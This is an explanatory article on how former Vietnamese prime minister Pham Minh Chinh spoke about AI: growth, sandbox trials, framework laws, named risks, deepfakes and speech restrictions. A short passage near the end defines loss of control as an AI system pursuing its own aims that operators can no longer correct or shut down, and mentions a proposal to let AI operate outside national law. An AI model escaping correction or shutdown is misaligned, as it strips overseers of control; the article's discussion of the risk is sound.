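# Pham Minh Chinh on AI: growth, risk and control

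## Who is Pham Minh Chinh, and what did he say about AI in his first years in office?

Pham Minh Chinh (born 10 December 1958) is a Vietnamese politician who served as prime minister from 5 April 2021 to 7 April 2026. He spent most of his early career in the Ministry of Public Security, which he joined as an intelligence officer in 1985 and where he rose to deputy minister. He then became Communist Party secretary of Quang Ninh province and later head of the Central Organizing Commission, which handles the Party's senior appointments. As prime minister he pushed for faster development of artificial intelligence (AI) and objected to officials' habit of banning whatever they did not know how to supervise. He also asked that AI stay safe and under control. Few of his remarks on AI from his first years in office were published, and those were mostly about investment, so they offer little help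 in judging how he weighed these aims.

### What a Vietnamese prime minister can decide

Vietnam is a one-party state, and its prime minister is not its most powerful official. The Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Communist Party, sets policy in numbered resolutions, which the rest of the state carries out. Chinh had sat on the Politburo since 2016. As prime minister he ranked third in the Party, behind the general secretary and the state president, so he could influence policy but not set it alone. The office has been weaker in the past. Pham Van Dong, the longest-serving prime minister, complained that he could not even choose his own ministers.

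The prime minister runs the government. The National Assembly elects him on the president's proposal, and he proposes ministers to the Assembly and chairs the cabinet, which drafts laws for the Assembly to pass. He can suspend or annul illegal orders by ministers and provincial chairmen. He can also act without the Assembly by issuing decisions (formal acts that adopt a strategy or programme, for example) and instructions to ministries.

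This makes his speeches harder to interpret than those of a head of government who also leads the ruling party. When Chinh told ministries how to write a law, he had real influence over the draft, but he could not pass the law himself. A phrase he used may also have come from a Politburo text that every senior official was repeating that month.

### The AI strategy he inherited

Vietnam adopted its national AI strategy ten weeks before Chinh took office. The Government of Vietnam's *National strategy for research, development, and application of artificial intelligence until 2030* (2021), issued as Decision 127 on 26 January 2021, was signed by Vu Duc Dam, a deputy prime minister under Chinh's predecessor, Nguyen Xuan Phuc. The text of CSIRO's *Analytical report National strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2030* (2025), a background study hosted by Australia's national science agency, was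 finished in 2020, while Vietnamese officials were still drafting the strategy.

The best-known target is for Vietnam to rank among the top four countries in ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations) and the top 50 in the world in developing, researching and applying AI by 2030. Other targets set the number of things that the state or its companies should have built by then.

| Target | By 2025 | By 2030 |
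|---|---|---|
| Rank within ASEAN | top 5 | top 4 |
| Rank in the world | top 60 | top 50 |
| Reputable AI brands | 5 | 10 |
| National centres for big data and high-performance computing | 1 | 3 |
| National AI innovation centres | 2 | 3 |
| Open data sets for AI research | no figure | 50 |

These objectives don't specify an index for checking the rankings. Rising one place in ASEAN and ten in the world over five years is also a fairly modest goal for a document that presents AI as a groundbreaking technology.

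The decision covers the dangers of AI in a few lines. It aimed to prevent abuse of the technology and leaks of private information when organisations share data. It assigned the Ministry of Public Security, where Chinh once worked, to prepare rules on privacy, human rights and security in the use of AI. The Ministry of Information and Communications was to write the rules for a sandbox, a controlled trial in which a new product or service runs under relaxed rules for a limited time and scope while regulators watch. Supervised trials of new technology were therefore already government policy when Chinh took office. This is not evidence of his own views, since he neither signed the decision nor headed the government that issued it.

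The strategy lasted for nearly all of his term. In December 2025 the science minister promised an updated version by the end of that year, explaining that AI is "a rapidly changing field" (Nguyen, 2025, *Minister of Science and Technology Nguyen Manh Hung speaks about AI*).

### How his words reach a reader

Most of what Chinh said in these years survives as state media reporting. The Vietnam News Agency (VNA), the state's wire service, owns VietnamPlus and the English-language daily Việt Nam News. VGP is the government's news portal, and VOV is state radio. Their reporters usually condense and paraphrase speeches, so English readers get a translation of a paraphrase. Quotation marks are rare, and the English wording inside them is normally a translator's.

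On 6 December 2021 Chinh addressed the third Industry 4.0 Summit in Hanoi. (Vietnamese officials use "Industry 4.0" and "Fourth Industrial Revolution" for the spread of AI, robotics and connected machines through the economy.) News reports emphasised different parts of the speech, so a reader of only one could miss much of what he said. VGP's *People is the target of development* (2021) has a few sentences on people as the centre of development, economic stability, social security, and infrastructure for digital transformation. The Hanoi Times' *Digital citizens stay core in push for digital society* opens with digital citizens. Vy's *PM addresses Industry 4.0 Summit* (2021) leads with Chinh's remark that Vietnam's internal resources are decisive and that outside resources matter for breakthroughs in technology, capital and management. The English version of Vy's article carries a notice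 that an AI platform translated it from the Vietnamese.

Several reports can also come from a single source. VGP's article on the summit ends with a VNA credit, which means the government portal was running the agency's copy.

VGP's version of the December speech doesn't mention AI, but it is so short that Chinh could have discussed the subject for ten minutes without it appearing there.

### What he said from 2021 to 2023

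The sources found for these years contain no statement by Chinh about a risk from AI. There are few of them, and none are from 2022, so they don't show what he did or didn't say about AI that year.

He made his fullest reported remarks on digital policy in 2021 on 2 September, speaking by video to the Global Trade in Services Summit in Beijing. VietnamPlus' *PM highlights promoting cooperation in digital transformation at global summit* (2021) summarises his five proposals, entirely in paraphrase. Four concern development goals, training, trade logistics and e-commerce. In the other, he called for stronger international agreements on digital technology, so that the digital economy could grow while countries protected cybersecurity and privacy, fought monopoly and dealt with unequal tax obligations. He added that Vietnam was willing to help build a suitable legal framework. He was therefore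 naming risks five months into the job, but he attached them to the digital economy as a whole, and the report does not mention AI.

Chinh's next statement on record came on 22 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, at a public dialogue with young people on building a skilled workforce for the "4.0 era". According to a Vietnamese-language account on the website of the Supreme People's Procuracy (2023), the state prosecution service, he urged the audience to lead in five fields. These included production, business and innovation in the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and the struggle against corruption, hostile forces and "thông tin xấu độc", roughly "bad and toxic information". That last phrase was the closest he came to mentioning a technological danger, and in context it was a political warning about content. He also advised his listeners to be neither too optimistic about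 opportunities nor pessimistic about difficulties. This advice fits his later position on AI, but he was talking about life in general.

On 14 June 2023 he returned to the Industry 4.0 Summit. According to VietnamPlus' *PM urges greater efforts to accelerate industrialisation and modernisation* (2023), he wanted strategies for the digital and semiconductor industries and a law on digital industry, an effort that led two years later to the Digital Technology Industry Law. He said that the government was trying to build enough capacity to manage development in the digital age. This remark touches on control, but it concerns the state's competence rather than any hazard. The article mentions AI only as the theme of a workshop held that morning, and it mentions no risk from AI.

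Two weeks later, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Tianjin, China, Chinh described six "headwinds" facing Vietnam and the world economy. The Forum's *Viet Nam Prime Minister* (2023) lists them as recession and inflation, the effects of the pandemic, geopolitical competition, the war in Ukraine, the exposure of developing countries to outside crises, and climate change. It quotes him directly, for instance on the war "jeopardising food security and energy security". AI is not on the list, but the session was about economic growth in a fragile year, and few heads of government would have named AI as a cause of that fragility in mid-2023.

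On 29 August 2023, Chinh and Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, met students in Hanoi. VietnamPlus (2023) reported that the students asked about policies to promote cooperation between the two countries' universities in research, innovation and AI.

Chinh's first reported conversation about AI itself took place on 18 September 2023 at Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most large AI models. He was in California during a trip to the United Nations General Assembly. Việt Nam News' *PM Chính visits Silicon Valley, calls for stronger investment* (2023) records that he and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, discussed "global AI development trends" and possible cooperation. Chinh asked for continued investment and said that he hoped for a production facility in Vietnam. Hoang (2023), in *PM urges Nvidia to set up Vietnam factory*, described the same two topics and the same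 request. What either man thought the trends were, or whether any of them troubled Chinh, neither account reveals. (Both also call Huang the company's chairman. He is its chief executive.)

Later that day he visited Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips, and Meta, the owner of Facebook. At Synopsys he asked for help with training and with Vietnam's National Innovation Centre. At Meta he did raise safety, saying he wanted cooperation on cybersecurity and network safety, and accurate information about relations between Vietnam and the United States. As in Beijing two years earlier, the reported concern was networks and content, and the article does not connect it to AI.

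Four days later, on 22 September, Chinh spoke to the General Assembly and did not mention AI. The full English text survives, so this omission is stronger evidence than his silence elsewhere. He listed arms races, weapons of mass destruction, the after-effects of the pandemic, weak growth, natural disasters, climate change, and problems of food, energy, water and cybersecurity. He also described crises of trust, cooperation, legal principles and resources, and recommended a "green, digital, circular, sharing and smart economy".

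Other leaders at the same meeting did talk about AI. The United Nations' *Weighing Benefits, Risks of Digital Revolution, Speakers in General Assembly Urge Action*, a press summary of the day, opens with it. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, warned that autonomous weapons would leave leaders far less time to decide. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted nations to address AI's dangers quickly and together, and Malta's Robert Abela called for global action to make the technology "a global good". Chinh was not alone in choosing other topics, since the summaries of the Malaysian and Thai prime ministers' speeches don't mention AI either. The summary of his own speech leaves out his reference to cybersecurity, which is another reason to be careful with speeches that survive only in condensed form.

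Huang came to Hanoi on 10 December 2023, and Chinh's requests to Nvidia were now more specific. He asked the company for a strategic vision of how it would help Vietnam build a semiconductor industry covering design, testing and packaging. He also asked it to cooperate on training facilities, design centres and data centres, and on developing chips and AI products, as VOV's *US chip giant aims to set up base in Vietnam* (2023) reported. VGP's *NVIDIA to turn Viet Nam into major chip manufacturing hub* (2023), on the government portal, has the commercial news in its headline. All of these requests were for capacity. A prime minister courting a chip supplier has little reason to bring up the dangers of its products, and state media have little reason to report it if he does, so the meetings with Nvidia are poor evidence of what he may have feared.

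### AI moves up the agenda, and Resolution 57

AI became more prominent in Chinh's public remarks in 2024. At that year's youth dialogue, on 26 March, he and his ministers answered questions about data protection, cybersecurity and jobs as AI develops, according to VOV (2024). In June, in remarks published by the World Economic Forum (2024), he named three factors shaping the future of the world. The first was the rapid advance of science and technology, "particularly in digitalization and artificial intelligence". AI was not on the six-item list he had presented to the same organisation a year earlier.

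The Party then set out its line on 22 December 2024, when the Politburo adopted Resolution 57, which calls for breakthroughs in science, technology, innovation and national digital transformation. Much of the resolution concerns funding. According to a later summary by VietnamPlus, the Politburo wants the state to channel its research budget mainly through dedicated funds, give more autonomy, simplify procedures, and set up venture capital funds that attract money from outside the budget. It also wants the state to accept the risks and delays that come with research. Risk here means that a publicly funded project may fail or produce results late, not that a working AI system may cause harm.

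Chinh's cabinet had to turn this line into bills. In April 2025 the Politburo added Resolution 66, on how the state makes and enforces laws. By the end of that year the National Assembly had passed a separate AI Law.

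## What did he want in place of "if it cannot be managed, ban it"?

Chinh wanted officials to let a new technology run on trial for a fixed period, then expand or stop it depending on the results. He also wanted short laws that set out principles and left the details to the government, which can change a decree faster than the National Assembly can amend a law. He explained both ideas on 23 November 2024, when a group of Assembly deputies discussed the draft Digital Technology Industry Law. He called the habit he opposed "if it cannot be managed, ban it" ("không quản được thì cấm"), but according to the reports, he used the phrase at other meetings, when speaking about law-making in general. To Lam, the Party's general secretary, had used it before him.

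### Where the phrase came from

To Lam, who was then also state president, opened the Assembly's autumn session on 21 October 2024. He asked for laws that would serve state management and encourage creativity, "resolutely abandoning the thinking of 'if you can't manage, then ban'" (Lê, 2024, *Abandoning the mindset of "if you can't manage it, ban it"*, in the newspaper Lao Động). Lao Động's *General Secretary and President*, a news report from the same morning, and VietNamNet's *Vietnam's need for legislative innovation to foster economic growth* give the same sentence in slightly different English. To Lam expected his audience to recognise the habit, so the phrase was probably already common among officials. He was the first of the leaders quoted here to use it, but he may not have coined it.

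Chinh had been asking for a similar balance before that. On 27 August 2024 he chaired a law-making session, a cabinet meeting that reviews draft laws before they go to the Assembly. Its agenda included the digital technology bill, and he wanted policies that were open and feasible "but controllable", as VietnamPlus' *Cabinet discusses building of three draft laws* paraphrased him. At another session on 23 September he said that laws must improve management and also make development easier, as Tiến Dũng (2024) reported in *Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh chaired Government's second law-building session*. Chinh does not mention bans in either report.

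His recorded uses of the phrase, or of close paraphrases, date from 2025:

- On 7 January, at a law-making session mostly about the structure of central and local government, he called for an end to merely prohibiting what the state cannot manage. VNA's *PM urges transformative approach to law-making* adds that he also objected to imposing controls without understanding their effects.
- On 19 March he told another session that new laws must get rid of the habit, according to Báo Hải Dương's *Law making must ensure the elimination of the mindset* (2025). The People's Army Newspaper, in what appears to be a report of the same session, has him rejecting "ban it if we can't control it" and asking for more power for local authorities.
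- On 22 May he criticised management that "restricts anything unmanageable", in the wording of Viet Nam News' *PM calls for shift in law-building mindset to ease development* (2025).

He used the phrase once more at a meeting of a committee on problems in the legal system, where he paired it with a second fault, "you don't know it, but you still manage it". VOV reports that the meeting was on a Sunday but does not give the date. AI came up there as a tool for drafting laws.

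None of these remarks was about how to regulate AI. The March session came closest, because its agenda included the Science, Technology and Innovation Law, which later supplied the sandbox rules for digital technology. Anyone who quotes the phrase as Chinh's view of AI regulation is therefore combining remarks from different occasions.

By then the Communist Party of Vietnam had combined the two subjects itself. On 30 April 2025 To Lam signed the Politburo's Resolution 66, *Về đổi mới công tác xây dựng và thi hành pháp luật* (2025) (roughly, "On renewing the making and enforcement of law"). In it the Politburo tells lawmakers to abandon "không quản được thì cấm" ("if it cannot be managed, ban it") once and for all. The same section lists AI, data and crypto-assets among the new matters that need a legal basis so that they can drive growth.

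Other officials repeated the phrase too. Tran Thanh Man, the Assembly's chairman, used it on 1 December 2024 (Vương, 2024, *Resolutely abandon the mindset of "if you can't manage it"*). He later presented it to a national conference as a requirement of Resolution 66 (Cao, *Resolutely abandon the mindset of banning if you can't control it*). By mid-2025 a Vietnamese politician who condemned the habit was following the Party line, so the phrase is weak evidence of what Chinh in particular thought, and his November speech is much better evidence.

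### The speech of 23 November 2024

*Law to embrace digital assets, AI, and semiconductors* (Nhĩ Anh, 2024) describes the bill under discussion as covering digital assets, AI, semiconductors and a sandbox. Phạm's *Prime Minister* gives the fullest English account of what Chinh said about it. That article reads like a machine translation, so its gist is more reliable than its wording.

Chinh began with the existing Law on Information Technology, which was written before cloud computing, connected devices and AI as it is today. He argued that when circumstances change, methods of management must change too. In Phạm's paraphrase, Vietnam must continue to let AI develop, "but it must be managed". Phạm reports no particular danger that this management was meant to prevent. Chinh said virtual assistants are "sometimes even smarter than our real assistants", but he seems to have meant this as an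 example of how times had changed, not as a warning. His calls for safe and controllable AI came in 2025.

His example of Bitcoin makes clearer what he meant by managing. He said people in Vietnam were already trading it and asked why the state had not put it under management. His complaint here was that officials had neither stopped the trade nor supervised it.

He said that controlled testing in sandboxes sounds right, but that officials who stay inside their own safe zone leave little room for creativity. He compared the limits to a "golden ring", probably a reference to "vòng kim cô", the band that tightens around the Monkey King's head in the Chinese novel *Journey to the West* and a common Vietnamese image for a constraint. He proposed controlling the length of a trial, which he considered more important and effective than controlling its scope or participants. After a one-year trial,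 for example, the state would expand it if it went well, or narrow and stop it if it went badly.

He also wanted the bill to become a framework law, which sets principles and leaves the details to the government, ministries and local authorities. To Lam had asked for the same a month earlier, according to VGP's *Top leader calls for strong innovation in law-making* (2024). But To Lam also stressed that legal provisions should stay stable for a long time, while Chinh told deputies not to be embarrassed about amending a law they had only just passed. If lawmakers now see a matter differently, he said, "we boldly amend it, it's that simple". The two positions are compatible if principles last and details change. Still, Chinh was more willing than To Lam to treat the law itself as provisional, and this is one of the few places where he did more than repeat the Party line.

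Much of the speech was about money. Chinh wanted land, electricity and cash incentives for chip makers, and said that Intel had cancelled an expansion in Vietnam for lack of them. He argued that if the state pays 20% of the cost of a factory, the investor pays the other 80% and cannot take the factory away afterwards. He was promoting a bill meant to attract industry, which may explain why he spent more time on the harm done by caution than on the harm a failed trial could do.

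### His rule applied to a hypothetical product

Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot that tells people whether their symptoms need a doctor. The product and the numbers are invented. A cautious regulator might limit the trial by scope and allow 2,000 patients at one hospital one conversation each. Under Chinh's rule, any clinic in the country could offer the chatbot for a year, and patients might have 500,000 conversations with it. Nobody knows in advance how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice, so the table covers two possible error rates, with each conversation treated as independent.

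| | Limited by scope (2,000 conversations) | Limited by time (500,000 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers expected, if 1 in 1,000 is dangerous | 2 | 500 |
| Chance that the trial shows none | 14% | almost zero |
| Dangerous answers expected, if 1 in 10,000 is dangerous | 0.2 | 50 |
| Chance that the trial shows none | 82% | almost zero |

Chinh has a point about narrow trials. At the lower error rate, the small trial would probably record no errors, and the regulator would approve a chatbot that would hurt people once millions used it. The large trial would almost certainly expose the fault, as long as someone collected the complaints.

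While the state tests the product, 50 or 500 people get dangerous advice. Total harm depends on how often the product fails, how many people use it and for how long, and a time limit limits only the last of these. This matters more for software than for most products, because the number of users can multiply in weeks without new factories. A year of open use is a reasonable way to test an app that schedules deliveries, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. For medical advice, it looks reckless unless officials can halt the trial early, or start with few users and admit more as the results come in.

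Phạm's report doesn't mention such a safeguard or a duty to report harm. The decision it describes seems to come after the year ends. Chinh may have taken emergency powers for granted, and he said that time matters more than scope without dismissing scope altogether.

A better argument for his rule than the one he gave is that the usual alternative to a trial in Vietnam has been no supervision at all. Nhan Dan's *Accelerating Sandbox Mechanism in Vietnam*, an article in the Party's newspaper, describes how the ride-hailing company Grab began operating in a legal grey area in 2014 and spent years in conflict with taxi firms while policymakers hesitated. Nguyen Quang Dong of the Institute for Policy Studies and Media Development told the paper that fraud was rampant in peer-to-peer lending, where websites match lenders with borrowers, and that consumers had suffered from the lack of a sandbox.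 A supervised one-year trial is an improvement on that, even if it limits only the duration. Grab also shows that the last step of Chinh's rule could be hard to carry out, because a popular service is difficult to shut down after a year, whatever the results.

### The sandbox in the draft and in the passed law

The 2021 national AI strategy required a ministry to write sandbox rules. Four years later, as the Assembly prepared for its ninth session, Nhan Dan reported that no sandbox had operated in Vietnam yet, although more than 50 countries and territories had adopted them. The digital technology bill was supposed to help change this, but Tran Van Khai, a deputy from Ha Nam province, thought it was too cautious.

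Khai accepted that the sandbox chapter was a big step forward. But he said Article 42 drew the sandbox's scope too narrowly, leaving out several sectors and kinds of innovator. He also objected that Article 12 listed broadly worded prohibitions and that the draft added new business conditions. He wanted the sandbox to cover every new digital product or service that existing law did not address, with simpler approval and fewer bans. He also wanted the government to be able to authorise trials temporarily. This is close to what Chinh had told deputies in November, and the bill Khai was criticising had come from Chinh's cabinet.

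The Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI) also objected to the draft's requirements that a product be innovative and low-risk. It said the first could shut out businesses that already operated without clear rules, and it thought the second missed the point of a trial. VCCI also warned that a firm admitted ahead of its rivals might dominate the market before they could start, and that officials who choose who goes first face conflicts of interest. Chinh's preference for limiting time rather than participants would address this last problem, because a trial open to every firm gives nobody a head start. The low-risk test is harder to dismiss because it limits harm during the trial, which a time limit cannot do. A regulator who drops it needs some other safeguard.

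On 14 June 2025 the Assembly passed the Digital Technology Industry Law, which contains Vietnam's first statutory rules on AI. The law's regulatory sandbox covers hardware, software, digital content and many related services, according to *Vietnam's Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), a summary by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. That is broad enough to include most AI products. The Science, Technology and Innovation Law sets the procedure. Participants need a special licence and may be exempt from liability. A trial can last up to three years, with one extension of up to three more.

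The state limits trials by time, as Chinh wanted, but the limit is six years, much longer than the one year he gave as an example. Trials also need a licence, so officials still decide who takes part. This fits poorly with his request of 23 July 2025, reported in VTV's *Prime Minister urges strengthened decentralisation in law-making* (2025), to shift from examining things beforehand to inspecting them afterwards.

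In finance his government kept tight limits on scope as well. Its decree on banking technology, in force from July 2025, admits only credit scoring, data sharing between banks and other firms, and peer-to-peer lending. Trials there can last two years, with at most two extensions of up to a year each. (The AI Law, passed that December, has a separate sandbox.)

Whether the liability exemption is fair depends largely on what it covers. In a separate resolution on international financial centres, the Assembly excused participants from liability for damage to the state, which has the right to risk public money. If the exemption for a medical chatbot also covered harm to patients, they would have to bear that harm despite having the least say in the trial.

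### Who writes the details

The argument for a framework law is that the government can update rules faster than the Assembly can. The Assembly normally holds two regular sessions a year, and an AI product can change several times between them. But Chinh was asking the legislature to leave more decisions to the executive, which he headed. His cabinet would then write the rules for a technology it was also trying to promote, and nobody outside the executive would vote on them.

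Moving decisions from the Assembly to the government reduces scrutiny, though less in a one-party state than in a parliament with an opposition. Khai could attack Article 42 because the bill set out the scope of the sandbox, so deputies and businesses could read and debate it before the vote. His own proposal to let the government authorise trials would have taken some decisions about that scope away from the Assembly.

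The bill before deputies in November was also detailed, with 73 articles in eight chapters, according to VietNamNet's *Superior policies urgently needed for Vietnam's digital technology growth*. On 27 February 2026, shortly before he left office, Chinh again said that laws should contain only fundamental matters and leave the rest to decrees, as reported in Báo Bắc Ninh's *PM orders further red tape cuts to ease compliance cost burden* (2026).

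In Resolution 66, the Politburo of the Communist Party of Vietnam set a limit on the framework approach that doesn't appear in Phạm's account of the November speech. The approach is for most laws, especially those meant to promote development, but laws on human rights, citizens' rights and court procedure must be specific. AI laws can fall into either group. A program that designs circuit boards is a matter of industrial policy, but one that recognises faces for the police affects citizens' rights, so by the Politburo's reasoning the Assembly should set detailed rules for it.

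A framework law also doesn't by itself stop officials from banning things. It gives ministries more freedom to write the rules, and a ministry that doesn't understand a new product can use that freedom to ban it faster than the Assembly could. Chinh's plan therefore relied on officials changing their habits, which may be why he repeated the phrase so often to the ministers who drafted the laws.

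## Which AI risks did he name, and did they gain weight by 2025?

In the fullest report of his November 2024 speech, Chinh wanted AI managed but named no specific danger. In 2025 he named several: AI might take people's jobs and creativity, poor countries might fall behind, governance might lag, and criminals had new tools. He usually gave these a sentence or two in speeches where he also called for faster development, and he seldom proposed measures to address them. He was also speaking about AI far more often by then, so the longer list does not by itself mean that he was more worried.

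### Jobs and creativity

Chinh made his clearest remark on 28 May 2025 in Kuala Lumpur, at a forum for ASEAN and the Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of six Arab monarchies. He appeared with Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, on a panel about "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country tailors to its own language and culture so that it need not rely entirely on American or Chinese models. When the discussion turned to AI's dangers, Chinh said there was no need to be afraid and that countries should promote AI more strongly while keeping its development open "but safe and controllable", Thanh Hà reported for Lao Động in *Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh*.

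Chinh also set a limit, which Gordon (2025) quotes in English in *Malaysia's prime minister thinks AI may need to operate independently*: "We cannot allow AI to prevail against humans, to entirely replace humans". Gordon is an editor at Fortune, the American magazine that hosted the forum, so here readers do not have to rely on Vietnamese state media.

Lao Động headlined its report "AI cannot completely eliminate human creativity", which is a comforting prediction. In the article, however, Chinh is quoted making a demand, "we cannot let AI beat humans or replace all humans", which would be unnecessary if AI were incapable of replacing people. According to Gordon, Chinh added that this is something "we simply shall not allow".

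Chinh's reason was that people invented AI. This works as a claim about who ought to be in charge, but it would be a poor basis for a forecast, because people also invented the power loom, which put hand weavers out of work.

The two versions also differ in how much he demanded. In Thanh Hà's version, people must not lose *all* their jobs or *all* their creativity, a condition a country could meet with most of its workforce unemployed. Gordon's version, that AI must not take away "the jobs we have", is much stricter, and no government promoting automation could promise it. Chinh does not explain in either account who would stop an employer from replacing staff, or how.

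His next step on jobs was more modest and more practical. In early January 2026 he told the education ministry to work with the home affairs and science ministries on a report about AI's effects on each sector of the economy, according to VGP's *Prime Minister calls for evaluating AI impacts on sectors, industries* (2026). The government would use it to plan retraining for workers in the most affected sectors. The order implies that AI will disrupt some jobs whether or not a prime minister allows it. The same instructions also called for "super data centers", wider 5G coverage and cloud computing able to handle AI. He wanted the report in the first quarter of 2026, and he left office a week after that quarter ended.

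### Ethics and access

On 6 July 2025 Chinh spoke in Rio de Janeiro at the summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. AI was the last of his three proposals, after reform of international institutions and freer trade. He wanted AI to serve people instead of replacing them, and he asked BRICS to help create a fair, secure, safe and accessible global system of AI governance. VietnamPlus' *PM puts forth three important proposals at expanded BRICS summit* (2025) reports that he also wanted AI to comply with "ethical values" and to balance innovation with social benefit.

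It is unclear from the reports which ethical failures he had in mind. He might have meant biased decisions, surveillance or something else. "Fair" is easier to interpret, because his requests were mostly about fairness between countries. In Rio he asked for cooperation on data centres, digital infrastructure and training so that everyone could benefit from AI. In Kuala Lumpur he had asked rich countries for cheap loans and technology transfer, and for help with laws, data systems and energy, as Viet Nam News' *ASEAN Summit* (2025) reported.

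Vietnam would gain from all of this, but the concern is reasonable. Peng Xiao, who runs the Emirati AI company G42, told the same panel that much of Africa still lacks reliable electricity. But the danger here is that a country gets too little AI, and the remedy is more AI. Chinh could press this concern without giving up any growth, so it is not evidence that he had become more cautious.

The language also suited his hosts. Brazil had made AI governance one of six core areas for its year as BRICS chair (Thuy Dung, 2025, *BRICS and Global South countries should pioneer in revitalizing multilateral cooperation*), and participants in the session widely endorsed the principle of "AI for all".

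He returned to these themes on 23 November at the G20 in Johannesburg, in a session on critical minerals, decent work and AI. The Star's *Vietnamese PM proposes three strategic priorities for fair and just future* (2025) reports that Chinh proposed an AI ecosystem "for humanity, not to replace humans" and mentioned risks "such as supply chain disruptions and governance gaps". Supply chain disruption is a trade problem, and although "governance gaps" comes closer to a worry about unsupervised AI, he gave no reported example. His remedy was for the G20 to set standards, which VOV's *Vietnam calls on G20 to set fair and transparent AI governance standards* (2025) describes as fair, transparent, inclusive, safe and ethical. Few governments would object to those qualities, and it is harder to decide what the standards should forbid.

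The danger Chinh raised most consistently was AI replacing people. He brought it up at all three summits, in Kuala Lumpur, Rio and Johannesburg.

### Crime, security and false information

Chinh gave a longer list of threats at home on 18 September 2025, at a national conference on "non-traditional security threats", a term for dangers other than military attack. The conference was about Resolution 147, a government strategy separate from the internet rules in Decree 147 (see below).

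Phạm's *Developing response scenarios to non-traditional security threats* only paraphrases Chinh's remarks. He described science and technology, AI and digital transformation as both an opportunity and a challenge for national security, because criminals use technology too. Traditional crimes had become more sophisticated, and online fraud and other high-tech and transnational crimes were increasing. He also listed risks to personal data, cyberattacks, data theft, fake news, and "distorted, bad and toxic" information. It isn't clear how much of this he blamed on AI, because he named it only once, alongside two much broader terms, and data theft and fake news existed long before criminals had AI.

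AI was also part of his answer. He wanted officials to use AI, big data and sensor networks to give early warning, model risks and forecast new threats. This is uncontroversial for floods or epidemics, but a system that gives early warning of fake news has to monitor what people write.

He had been concerned about online fraud since at least 17 May, when he asked the police and science ministries and the central bank to do more against it (Nguyễn, 2025, *PM requires more measures to prevent online fraud*).

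On 25 October 2025 Vietnam hosted the signing of the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, or Hanoi Convention, a treaty that helps police forces share digital evidence across borders. Chinh gave the keynote speech at the discussion that followed, and the risks he named were cybercrime and cyberattacks. "Without strong cyber security, there will be no safe digital society!" he said, as translated by Ha Van (2025) in *Prime Minister calls on '5 countries to step up' implementation*. The reports of the speech don't show him discussing criminals' use of AI, though the subject clearly fit the occasion. The World and Vietnam Report's *Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh emphasizes cybersecurity as 'backbone'* mentions AI only in a list of technologies behind recent progress. Chinh put the damage from cybercrime at 3–5% of global GDP and did not estimate AI's share.

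He then called for five actions, which Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security's *Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh calls on countries to take “Five Strengthenings* (2025) lists as international partnerships, national laws that match the treaty, investment in cybersecurity infrastructure, trained specialists, and participation in international legal frameworks. None of them was specific to AI. (In Ha Van's English version the second to fifth actions are "Monday" to "Thursday", because Vietnamese uses the same words for ordinal numbers and weekdays. Some of these translations are that rough.)

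The speaker of Uzbekistan's lower house did link AI to crime, telling the session that digital technology, AI and cryptocurrencies had given rise to new forms of it. VGP's *Pham Minh Chinh, António Guterres co-chair press conference* (2025) quotes Chinh as arguing that day, alongside the UN secretary-general, that nobody is safe while others "remain vulnerable to cyber threats". He does not mention AI there either.

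### Deepfakes and loss of human control

A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. By 2025 people were making deepfakes of Vietnam's own leaders. SGGP, the Party's newspaper in Ho Chi Minh City, described a TikTok channel that imitated the faces and voices of senior state leaders and made them appear to comment on a car accident in Hanoi and a fatal fire. The clips drew hundreds of thousands of views.

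Chinh does not use the word "deepfake" in any of the speeches described here. His nearest terms are "fake news" and "false information", from the September conference. His ministries, however, have warned about deepfakes. The police cybersecurity department reported that more than 60% of the channels spreading disinformation in 2023 operated from abroad, and that many of them used deepfakes to forge the voices and images of celebrities or leaders. In January 2026, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Law on Artificial Intelligence establishes a mechanism to control high-tech fraud* (2026) listed deepfakes among the most common AI scams. According to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam strengthens protection of human civil rights in cyberspace*, the new Cybersecurity Law, which the police ministry was drafting in 2025, bans using deepfakes to fabricate information for illegal purposes.

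Loss of control is a different danger. Researchers use the term for an AI system that pursues its own aims and that its operators can no longer correct or shut down. In the remarks quoted here, Chinh came closest to this in Kuala Lumpur, when he demanded that AI not "beat" humans, or "prevail against" them in the other version. The rest of the sentence is about jobs and creativity, so he was probably thinking of economic competition. A fuller record of his speeches might contain something more explicit.

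Chinh used "controllable" to refer to the way AI develops, which he called a matter for managers, businesses and technology companies. His reported remarks do not address the possibility that a company's engineers may struggle to predict what their system will do, even when the state supervises the company closely. Anwar came close to raising this problem in Kuala Lumpur when he suggested that countries might need rules letting AI operate without being subject to national law, rather like embassies. That idea is hard to reconcile with keeping AI under control, but neither Gordon nor Thanh Hà records a reply from Chinh.

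### Who gets punished for false information?

Vietnam already punished false information before AI made forgery easy, and human rights groups object that the authorities use these powers against critics. Much of the dispute concerns Article 331 of the penal code, on abusing democratic freedoms. Human Rights Watch counted at least 124 people sentenced under it between 2018 and February 2025, according to The Star's *HRW* (2025). The group found that prosecutors were now using it against ordinary social media users who complained about Party officials. In 2025, the authorities also targeted people who posted about religious freedom, land rights and corruption, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vietnam repression intensifies amid political turmoil* (2026). A lawyer told SGGP that prosecutors could also use Article 331 against people who make AI fakes.

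Chinh's government added Decree 147, which took effect in December 2024. It requires social media users to verify their accounts with a phone number or national ID, and gives companies 24 hours to remove posts that the state considers illegal. It also bars users from citizen journalism. In CBS News' *Vietnam's "Decree 147" crackdown on social media slammed* (2025), Ben Swanton of The 88 Project, a human rights group, said the decree would turn an existing chilling effect into "an icy stranglehold on free speech". The 88 Project said police in one province had gone through the profiles of 13,328 members of a Facebook group, identified 20 who lived in the province, and visited their homes to demand that they leave the group. The authorities did not answer CBS News' request for comment.

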